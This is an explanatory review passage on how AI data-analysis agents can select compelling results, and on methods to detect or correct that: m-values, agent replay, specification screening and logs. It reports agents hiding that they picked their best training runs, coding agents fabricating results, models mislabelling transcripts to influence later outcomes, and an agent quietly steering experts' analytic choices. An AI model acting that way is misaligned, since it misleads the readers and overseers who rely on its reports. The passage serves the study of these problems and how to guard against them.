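An AI analyst can search for a compelling result without preferring a particular answer. Luna gave a pro-immigration client an unwelcome result because it preferred clear results to unclear ones. When each analysis takes little time or computation, the AI can run many, and the best of many is more extreme than the best of a few. The search misleads readers only if they see just the chosen result, since anyone who saw all the results could tell how unusual it was. An AI with no preference adds scatter to the results but does not bias them in one direction. If someone fixes the analysis in advance, the AI has nothing to choose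 from.

An AI could describe the 1,000 pupils in the tutoring study from the first section accurately without its wording revealing which conclusion it favours. An AI that favoured the programme could write, "Among pupils with similar grades and family incomes, those who had tutoring passed 6.0 percentage points more often (p = 0.03)." An AI that opposed it could write, "Among pupils with the same grades, those who had tutoring passed no more often than the others."

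Either report would pass the usual checks. The figures would match the output, rerunning the code would reproduce them, and a reviewer would find an ordinary regression with sensible covariates. These checks cover only the reported analysis, and detecting the selection requires comparing that analysis with the ones left out.

Stricter review can leave most of the exaggeration in place. Suppose an AI runs 100 independent analyses of an effect that is really zero, and a reviewer would reject half of them. The AI can still report the largest estimate from the other 50. By the earlier formula for the best of many estimates, this lowers the average exaggeration from about 2.5 standard errors to 2.3. Review would help more if the flawed analyses tended to give the most extreme results.

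A reader can learn more by asking the AI what other analyses it ran and what they showed. The AI must then either reveal those results or give a false answer, which the reader can check against a log. This works only for analyses the AI ran. An AI that looked at the data, chose one test to suit them, and ran only that test could truthfully say that it ran nothing else.

### Where a preference could come from

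The evidence is strongest for preferences that come from the user's request. In the five-persona experiment, agents asked to find support for the hypothesis declared it supported much more often than the others did. The null trials fit this pattern but can't establish it, because every agent was asked for something compelling. Without a comparison group that was free to report finding nothing of interest, we can't tell how much of the 54% to 98% came from that request.

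A preference could also come from training. Developers train models partly on ratings of their answers, and if raters prefer clear findings to inconclusive ones, a model could learn to look for clear findings without being asked. The null trials hint at this, because four models given the same request behaved very differently. Something about how their developers built them must matter, but the trials don't show that it was training on ratings.

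Studies of AI systems that carry out whole research projects give mixed evidence. Many of the known problems are fabrications. *Beyond fabrication* (2026), a paper on misattributed numbers in AI-written research, cites a benchmark in which coding agents produced fabricated or invalid results in about 80% of the cases examined. Comparing those reports with the logs can expose the errors.

*Beyond fabrication* also describes agents selecting results in a 2026 evaluation called InnovationEval. The agents trained nearly identical models many times, submitted the best result for each data set, and mentioned this only in passing or not at all. Their transcripts show that they knew they were doing this. Most of the claimed improvement disappeared without the selection that went beyond the task's rules. But the agents were trying to improve on a result, so their preference for the best results may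 have come from the task and not from training.

*The More You Automate, the Less You See* (2025) argues that the risk is greater with AI systems than with human researchers because they can produce and compare many candidates quickly. Its test for selection requires a system to keep a version-controlled log of every experiment, since the finished paper would not show which candidates the system had dropped.

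In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), by contrast, researchers read the raw model output and all the submitted code and found no sign that agents had hidden or misrepresented experiments. Seven of 11 people asked had expected the agent to p-hack or cherry-pick. Instead, the agents dropped their initial marketable claims in favour of negative results. Some of the collaborators worried that the agents had settled on a negative result too early, which would also be a bias. Two case studies are enough to show that agents don't always select for a compelling result, but too few to estimate how often they do.

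Finally, an AI system might have a preference of its own, such as wanting its safety record to look good. Lynch, Hughes and colleagues describe experimental scenarios in which models mislabelled transcripts to influence what happened later. A wrong label is a false statement, however, so an audit can find it. There seems to be no published test of whether a model analyzing data about itself chooses among sound analyses in its own favour. Researchers could easily test this by giving an agent the same null data twice, once labelled as its own safety results and once as a competitor's, and comparing what it reports.

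### Experts who work with the agent

Someone who works alongside an agent can see far more than the reader of a finished report. This is becoming common. Anthropic's *Coding agents in the social sciences* (2026), a survey of 1,260 social scientists, found that 20% had adopted coding agents by early 2026. Researchers usually assume that they still make the important decisions, according to Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts’ judgment calls* (2026), which summarizes an experiment on this question.

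In that experiment, published in October 2026 as *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin asked 50 specialists in causal analysis to evaluate an advisory programme for a fictional farming cooperative. Each specialist worked with Claude Code, made four analytic decisions that each had two defensible options, and then recommended expanding or ending the programme. According to *AI advice and expert judgment* (Turner, 2026), the decisions included whether to measure yield per hectare or per unit of operating cost, and whether to compare farms' levels of productivity or their changes over time.

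A coin flip determined which option the agent would favour for each decision, and the participants did not know this. KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026) reports that the agent had hidden instructions to argue honestly, falsify nothing and change its mind if the data clearly supported the other option.

The participants chose the agent's option 86% of the time, when ignoring the agent would have given 50%. This means they were 72 percentage points more likely to choose an option if the agent favoured it than if it favoured the alternative. If nobody deliberately chose the opposite of what the agent suggested, the coin determined 72% of the decisions, and the other 28% would have been the same whichever option the agent favoured. Even participants who had already taken a side were 53 points more likely to switch if the agent disagreed with them than if it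 agreed.

A fifth coin flip decided which final recommendation the agent would favour, but this had a smaller and less certain effect of 17 points (p = 0.069). The agent's positions on the four earlier decisions were enough to predict 82% of the recommendations, compared with 61% for always guessing the more common one. The cooperative wanted a productivity gain of about 3% to 4%, according to IT之家's *AI悄悄“带偏”专家* (2026), a Chinese news report, so choices that moved the estimate past that threshold could decide the recommendation. An agent may therefore influence a conclusion without arguing for it, by persuading people on a few earlier technical decisions. This part of the analysis was exploratory, and with 50 participants the improvement over guessing comes to about ten recommendations.

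More than half the participants rated the recommendation as more their own than the agent's. When they justified their choices, 77% repeated the agent's arguments, sometimes almost word for word, and 15% mentioned the agent. Someone who reads such a justification will therefore rarely learn that an AI supplied it. The participants weren't necessarily hiding the agent's role, since a person who is asked why an option is good will naturally give the argument for it rather than its source.

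Herdağdelen and colleagues cannot say whether the participants were persuaded or just went along. People may resist more in their own research than in an hour's work for an invented client. KIberblick notes that the researchers registered their analysis plan only after the first 17 participants had started, but an effect as large as 72 points is unlikely to depend on that.

The agent's preferences in this experiment were random, so they would cancel out across many participants. They may not cancel out in ordinary use, because copies of a model may tend to make the same choice, as the Codex agents did when measuring trading volume. If they do, researchers who accept their agent's suggestion will agree with one another for reasons that have little to do with the evidence.

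IT之家 reports serious flaws in 55% of the analyses done without AI and in 6% of those done with it. A reviewer looking for errors would therefore have preferred the AI-assisted analyses, even though the coin toss had steered them.

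## Detecting and correcting a selected analysis

A finished report describes one analysis and leaves out the others that its author ran, or would have run on different data. Gunsilius and colleagues show how much that omission can hide. They gave GPT-6-Luna a menu of 108 regressions of support for welfare on immigration and told it which rule to follow in choosing one. On the full data, three different rules led to the same regression, with a p-value of 0.026:

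| Rule | Reported p-value | p-value that allows for the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Report a regression named in advance, whatever it shows | 0.026 | 0.026 |
| Report the regression with the most negative *t*-statistic | 0.026 | 0.038 |
| Report the named regression if it is negative and significant, and otherwise the most negative alternative | 0.026 | 0.350 |

The last column gives the chance of a p-value of 0.026 or lower if there were no effect and the rule had led to this regression. Under the last rule that chance is 35%, because the agent usually drops the named regression when it isn't significant.

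Telling these three results apart requires information from outside the reports, such as other analyses of the same data or the same agent's choices on different data. Reading the reports or rerunning the code would not be enough.

### Comparing a result with other defensible analyses

Miao and colleagues ask how unusual a result is among the results of other defensible analyses of the same data. Their *m-value* is twice the smaller tail share:

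*m* = 2 × min(share of analyses with a result at or below the reported one, share with a result at or above it)

If 20 of 1,000 defensible analyses give an estimate at least as high as the reported one, the m-value is 0.04. The m-value compares the reported estimate with those from other analyses of the same data, whereas a p-value compares it with what the same analysis might give on new data. Someone who picked an analysis at random from the set would get an m-value below 0.05 only 5% of the time.

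Nobody has a complete list of the defensible analyses, so Miao and colleagues use AI analysts to estimate the m-value in a procedure they call the *Agentic Bootstrap*. A language model writes opposing and neutral personas for the research question, and agents with those personas search and log specifications as in the persona experiment. The specifications that pass review form the reference set, and the reported result's position in that set gives its m-value.

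For immigration, the reference set is the 4,392 specifications that passed, out of more than 6,000. It cost about $100, and researchers can use it to judge any other report on the same data and question. The middle 95% of the *Z*-statistics ran from −5.3 to 2.9, so the same data could support a strongly negative effect or a significantly positive one. The middle 95% of the estimates covered a range 2.8 times as wide as a typical analysis's 95% confidence interval. Because the *Z*-statistics lean negative, a report with a *Z* of −4 is ordinary, while one with a *Z* of +3 has an m-value below 0.05.

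Miao and colleagues then looked up 897 models that 42 human teams had reported. Of these, 13.5% had an m-value below 0.05 and 1.8% had one below 0.01, compared with the 5% and 1% expected from random picks. Among statistically significant models, 40% of the human teams' and 16.7% of the agents' had an m-value below 0.05. Miao and colleagues consider this consistent with substantial selective reporting.

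There are other possible explanations. These teams reported about 21 models each on average, so most of the models were not a single result picked out of many. The agents' specifications had also been corrected for errors and the human ones had not, so a human model could look extreme only because its standard error was too small. One of the paper's examples has an estimate of −0.35 and a *Z* of −12.2. On the study's usual scale, that would mean support falls by 35 points for each extra percentage point of immigrants, which looks more like a mistake or a different unit than selection. Its m-value was 0.03, so about 65 of the agents' reviewed specifications had a *Z* at least as negative. The review may therefore have missed some standard errors that were too small.

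### Why an unusual analysis can be the best one

An m-value measures how common a result is, and the best analysis may be rare. In one example from the first section, only one combination in 32 used the better option at all five forks, and with six forks it would be one in 64. If that combination also gives the highest estimate, its m-value is 2/64, or 0.03, and a reader who distrusts small m-values will distrust the only analysis that used the better option at every fork. A small m-value is a good reason to ask which choices made the result unusual and whether the analyst can defend them.

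Those choices are often easy to find. Miao and colleagues trained a classifier to predict from an analysis's description whether its estimate would be positive. Given one positive and one negative analysis, it ranked the positive one higher 92% of the time. The outcome variable, the countries included and the immigration measure were among the best predictors.

The m-value also depends on whose analyses are in the reference set, an objection that Gunsilius and colleagues raise and Miao and colleagues acknowledge. If 20 of 1,000 analyses match or exceed a reported result, the m-value is 0.04. Adding 100 analyses by agents with a more extreme persona, 30 of which are at least as high as the reported result, raises the share to 50 of 1,100 and the m-value to 0.09, although neither the data nor the report has changed.

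Miao and colleagues checked this by building a second reference set with Codex. The two sets ranked the human models very similarly (a correlation of 0.93) and agreed on 93% of the decisions about which had an m-value below 0.05, though putting none of the models below 0.05 would have agreed with the first set 86.5% of the time. Both sets could also miss the same kinds of analysis. About a fifth of the human models belonged to a family that the agents never used. And since newer AI models did not follow the immigration personas, assigning personas may no longer produce a wide range of analyses.

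Even with a perfect reference set, the m-value would miss most short searches. If an analyst takes the highest of ten random draws from the set, the m-value falls below 0.05 only 22% of the time (1 − 0.975¹⁰). For the highest of 100 draws, it does so 92% of the time. The joint test for specification curves cannot detect the searches that the m-value misses, because it requires a set of specifications fixed in advance, and these agents planned each round after seeing the results of the last.

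### Replaying the agent on other data

Gunsilius and colleagues correct the p-value by measuring how much the agent's choice depended on it. Call the reported p-value *u*. If there is no effect and the test is valid, a p-value of *u* or lower turns up with probability *u*. But the reader sees the analysis only because the agent chose it, so the relevant probability is the one among data sets on which the agent makes that choice. Bayes' rule gives

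P(*p* ≤ *u* | chosen) = *u* × P(chosen | *p* ≤ *u*) / P(chosen)

The fraction on the right is the selection multiplier from the previous section, so

corrected p-value = reported p-value × selection multiplier

Suppose an agent chooses between two analyses and picks the first with probability 1 − *p*, where *p* is the first analysis's p-value. It picks the first analysis 99% of the time when *p* is 0.01 and 20% of the time when *p* is 0.80. With no effect, every p-value is equally likely, so the agent picks the first analysis half the time overall. When *p* is 0.05 or lower, it averages 0.025, so the agent picks the first analysis 97.5% of the time. The multiplier is 0.975/0.5, or 1.95, which corrects a p-value of 0.05 to 0.0975. When the agent reports the first analysis, a test at the 5% level therefore gives a false positive 9.75% of the time, the same rate as for the analyst in an earlier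 section who tested whichever of two groups showed the larger gap.

With a real agent nobody knows these probabilities, but anyone with the data and the prompt can estimate them:

1. Save the prompt, the reported p-value and the program that runs only the chosen analysis.
2. Draw random subsamples of the data and run the program on each. Put those with a p-value of *u* or lower in a favourable group and the rest in another.
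3. Reset the agent and give it the original prompt with each subsample, so that it starts from nothing and chooses an analysis again.
4. Once it has committed to an analysis, show it a description of the original and ask whether the two have the same model and null hypothesis.
5. Calculate how often the agent chose the original analysis in the favourable group (*f*) and in the other group (*g*).

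The multiplier is then

*f* / (*u* × *f* + (1 − *u*) × *g*)

For the pro-immigration think tank's brief, *u* was 0.0123, *f* was 79/500 and *g* was 32/500. That makes the multiplier 0.158/0.0652, or 2.42, and raises the p-value to 0.0299. The table adds the minimum-wage study, which Gunsilius and colleagues ran with several models:

| Analysis | Reported p-value | Chosen again, favourable subsamples | Chosen again, other subsamples | Multiplier | Corrected p-value | Upper limit |
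|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immigration brief, GPT-6-Luna | 0.0123 | 15.8% | 6.4% | 2.42 | 0.0299 | below 0.05 |
| Minimum wage, GPT-6-Luna | 0.0252 | 12.6% | 7.2% | 1.72 | 0.0433 | 0.052 |
| Minimum wage, GPT-6.1-Sol | 0.027 | 18.1% | 8.9% | 1.98 | 0.053 | 0.062 |
| Minimum wage, Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0.041 | 90.2% | 90.4% | 1.00 | 0.041 | 0.042 |

*The upper limit is a one-sided 95% bound that allows for the limited number of replays.*

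Gunsilius and colleagues count a result as significant only if the upper limit is below 0.05. The immigration result meets that standard, and Luna's minimum-wage result narrowly misses it. Sonnet's p-value was higher than Luna's uncorrected one, but it needs no correction.

The subsamples have to look like real data, because an agent may react to anything odd in its files. In early runs, agents noticed that the sample size in the codebook didn't match the data and spent part of their analysis trying to reconcile the two. Gunsilius and colleagues therefore updated the codebook for each subsample. They also drew each subsample without replacement, so no person or country appeared twice.

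### How well the correction works

Gunsilius and colleagues could check the replay method in the experiment with 108 regressions, because they knew the rules and could calculate the exact p-values. Replaying the agents gave corrected p-values of 0.026, 0.035 and 0.366 for the three rules, close to the exact values of 0.026, 0.038 and 0.350. Under the last rule, the agents chose the original regression in 198 of 200 favourable subsamples and only nine of the 200 others.

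They also tested the correction on data with no effect and on simulated trials in which the employment programme really did raise employment:

| Data | Significant with a test fixed in advance | Significant after the replay correction |
|---|---|---|
| No effect, simple simulated selection rule | 5% | 4.2% |
| No effect, simulated trials | 5% | 5.1% |
| No effect, real studies with a placebo treatment | 5% | 5.9% |
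| Employment raised by 6.2 points | 79% | 49.5% |
| Employment raised by 9.6 points | 99% | 87.9% |

*The 5% figures are the intended rate. Apart from the first row, GPT-6-Luna chose the analyses.*

This is a large improvement, since nearly all of Luna's results on data with no effect were significant before correction. The exact rates are uncertain, because 5.1% is only five of 99 trials and is compatible with a true rate of roughly 2% to 11%. Some of the improvement also comes from 19 trials that the method could not assess, because Luna never chose its original analysis again in 640 replays. The method counts these results as not significant, but a user learns from them only that the agent's choice was too erratic to correct.

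The correction reduces power. The corrected test detected the smaller true effect about half the time, compared with 79% for a researcher who had named the outcome in advance. Part of the loss occurred because Luna sometimes led with an outcome that the programme had not changed.

The agents' own corrections for multiple testing take less computation, but they can be much too severe. Sol counted 26 specifications in the minimum-wage study and raised its p-value from 0.027 to 0.70, while the replay correction raised it to only 0.053. Multiplying by the number of tests treats the agent as if it would report any of the 26 that came out significant, and as if the tests had little in common. The count can also be too low. In the replays, 25% to 36% of Sol's choices were outside the original 26, and Sol produced 129 different analyses in total.

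Gunsilius and colleagues compared the two approaches on 49 simulated trials with a real effect. Sol had reported the same analysis in all 49, and also in 51 trials with no effect. Sol's own treatment of the results kept 30 of the 49 effects. Correcting for Sol's selection, by ranking each p-value among those from the 51 no-effect trials, kept 39. Sol had applied no correction in nine of the 49 trials, so whether an effect was kept depended partly on whether Sol happened to correct the result.

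### What the replay correction assumes

The prompt must be fixed before anyone sees the results. If a user reads the first answer, asks for "something stronger" and submits the second, replaying the final prompt misses the user's own selection, which cannot be replayed.

The agent must also describe its analysis truthfully and recognise when two analyses match. Gunsilius and colleagues call this assumption "trust your agent". For the minimum-wage study, they relaxed it by having the stronger GPT-6.1-Sol check Luna's matches. An agent that misreported its model could make the multiplier too low or too high, which would make the p-value wrong.

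The hardest assumption to check is that the agent selects in much the same way on a subsample as on the full data. Suppose the effect on a second outcome is clear enough in 2,000 people to draw the agent's attention, but can't be seen in 200. The agent then faces a different choice in the replays, and running more of them only gives a more precise estimate of the wrong multiplier. The theory also requires the subsample to be a very small share of the data. It was a tenth in the simulated trials, but more than a third in the two applications (16 of 46 countries and 150 of 410 restaurants). Finally, the saved program must give valid p-values on the subsamples, which is doubtful when standard errors are clustered on only 16 countries.

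The method needs independent units, such as people or whole countries, so it cannot be used on a single series of market prices like the one in the SPY study. It also needs many replays; the minimum-wage study used 3,000 per model. Choosing an analysis took the agent up to 157,000 times as long as running it. The correction does not shrink an exaggerated estimate or remove confounding. For example, a corrected p-value of 0.03 does not account for the many other differences between the countries compared in the immigration brief.

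### An ordinary result can still be a selected one

Gunsilius and colleagues also calculated an m-value for the immigration brief. They ran 60 sessions on the full data: 20 with the original prompt, 20 with a prompt for a team that wanted less immigration, and 20 with a prompt for a nonpartisan team. The logs contained 811 analyses, and about 12% had a *Z* at least as negative as the brief's −2.63. The m-value was 0.23, which is far from unusual, but the multiplier of 2.42 showed that the agent's choice depended on the result.

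Both figures can be right because they measure different things. The m-value compares the brief's result with what other analyses of the same countries would show. The multiplier compares the agent's choices across different sets of countries. The agent had led the brief with the clearest of six negative results. The lowest of six random draws typically falls near the 11th percentile of a distribution, which gives an m-value of about 0.22. An m-value of 0.23 is therefore about what we would expect from a search this short, even though the search made the p-value too small.

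Conversely, if a researcher registers an unusual method in advance and reports the result whatever it is, the multiplier is exactly 1, though the m-value may be tiny. The p-value then needs no correction, but readers should still ask whether the method is good.

Miao and colleagues suggest reading the p-value and m-value together and treating a significant result with an unremarkable m-value as a robust signal. The brief's result would meet this standard, even though 88% of the analyses in the logs gave a less negative result. A large m-value shows that a result is not extreme, but it doesn't show that most analyses support it.

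### Screening the forks before running them

Gao and Xiao measure that support directly. Their system first checks that it can reproduce a published paper's main result from the paper's data and code. One AI agent then lists the points where the analysis could have been done differently, and a second agent rates every option as valid, questionable or invalid before anyone has run the alternatives. The second agent applies the criteria that Simonsohn and colleagues proposed for specification curves and also decides which significance test will count. A third agent runs the resulting grid of analyses, and a fourth checks the code.

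Keeping these jobs apart stops an agent from approving an option because of the estimate it produces. The code review also found five errors serious enough to invalidate results, and about 40 other major errors, across ten assessments. One agent had labelled an invalid procedure a randomisation test, and another had built a placebo test that picked up the real effect, both of which would have produced believable numbers.

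Gao and Xiao applied the system to ten papers from a leading management journal, which they keep anonymous. The agents listed 1,857 options and rated 281 of them invalid. A specification *survives* if it has the published sign and is significant at the 5% level under the chosen test:

| Paper | Specifications | Published sign | Survive | Decisive fork |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 216 | 100% | 30% | whether to adjust for variables measured after the policy change |
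| B | 243 | 72% | 9% | the level at which to cluster standard errors |
| C | 176 | 95% | 3% | the level at which to cluster standard errors |
| D | 192 | 99% / 40% | 78% / 7% | whether to use a subsample defined by choices made after treatment |
| E | 108 | 22% | 0% | whether units already treated can serve as comparisons |
| F | 96 / 74 | 100% / 68% | 67% / 20% | how to express the treatment in the secondary analysis |
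| G | 110 | 95% | 17% | how to clean the sample, and how to test with few clusters |
| H | 180 | 77% | 0% | whether to test by redrawing the random assignment |
| I | 168 | 64% | 10% | whether to adjust for the groups' different trends |
| J | 192 | 93% | 47% | whether to require no apparent effect before the treatment |

*Paper D has two outcomes, and Paper F has a main and a secondary analysis.*

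The direction of an effect was usually more robust than its statistical significance. Paper C had clustered its standard errors on units smaller than the areas that received the treatment, which is like treating pupils of one school as unrelated in the tutoring study. Clustering by area raised the p-value from below 0.001 to 0.15 and left the estimate unchanged. All 216 estimates for Paper A were positive, but the typical one was about half the published size.

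Paper H had a more basic problem. When the agents redrew its random assignment so that the treatment could have no effect, the paper's method still gave estimates averaging about four fifths of the published estimate.

Each assessment took two to five hours of agent time and cost $28 to $96. These ten papers cannot show how fragile published research is in general, because Gao and Xiao drew only five of them at random. They chose three others while building the system and two for their subject matter.

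### What a low survival rate can and cannot show

A low survival rate does not prove that the authors selected their result. If a study has 30% power, only about 30% of its valid specifications will be significant on average, even when the effect is real and nobody has searched for a significant result. Journals also prefer significant results, so a published analysis may stand out from neighbouring specifications because a journal selected it. Paper B had a survival rate of only 9%, but its second research design, which the grid left out, supported its conclusion much more consistently.

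A high rate can mislead too. In Paper J, 91 specifications survived, but 90 of them also showed an "effect" before the treatment, so something other than the treatment probably produced it.

Some details are more suggestive than the rates. In one paper, of the ways of constructing the sample that were examined, only the published one gave a result significant at the 5% level. In another, a test from an earlier public version was missing from the published one, and it was still not significant when the agents ran it. Five of the ten papers made an explicit claim about robustness or a diagnostic check that their own data did not support. One stated that clustering at the treatment level made no difference, but every main result lost significance when the agents tried it. Gao and Xiao don't infer intent from this, since authors may have had good reasons they never wrote down.

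The screening is itself open to analytic flexibility. When another company's model repeated all ten assessments, it reached the same overall verdict on six. Three of the four disagreements were about which significance test should count. For Paper H, the survival rate was 0% under one model's choice and 38% under the other's. For Paper I, the second model did not adjust for the groups' different trends and reported 46% instead of 10%.

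A decision can also change after the work has begun. In Paper A, the code reviewer moved the placebo dates further from the real policy change because most of the original comparison windows had included that change. The reason was sound, but the joint test went from not significant (p = 0.09 or 0.12, depending on the statistic) to significant (p = 0.035 for the median estimate). Gao and Xiao report both versions, which lets readers judge the revision.

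### What logs and prompts add

A log shows which analyses an agent ran and the order in which it saw the results. In the minimum-wage replays, 98% of Luna's runs produced an estimate before writing any script to keep, and about 24% edited the final analysis script after starting the report. A reader of the finished report would not know about either step, though neither proves that the agent selected a result. The Agentic Bootstrap also depends on logs, because it counts the analyses that an agent tried and dropped.

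A log can still be incomplete. OpenAI's models return only summaries of their reasoning, so a comparison that the model makes in its reasoning may not appear in the log. A user can also run several sessions and submit only the log of the one whose result they prefer. The sessions may differ, since the model led with a different analysis from the original in seven of the 20 repeat runs of the pro-immigration brief. To rule out this selection, readers would need a record of every session on the data, preferably one that the user cannot edit.

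The prompt matters because it is part of the selection. A reader who knows that the user asked for "the most compelling finding" has reason to discount the p-value before seeing any log. A reader can also rerun the prompt, but only with its exact wording, the data, the codebook, the model version, the tools and the settings. Miao and colleagues similarly note that others can reproduce m-values only if the published protocol includes the personas and prompts. Even with full disclosure, nobody can rerun the prompt on the same model once the company has withdrawn it.

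Gao and Xiao propose a simpler disclosure that needs no AI. Authors would list the important alternatives they considered but did not use, with a brief reason for each. This depends on the authors' honesty, but it gives reviewers specific statements to check against the data.

Preregistering the analysis, the prompt and the model prevents the selection instead of correcting it, but it also rules out much of the exploration that makes an agent useful. A researcher with plenty of data can keep that exploration by letting the agent search one half of the data, then running its chosen analysis once on the other half.
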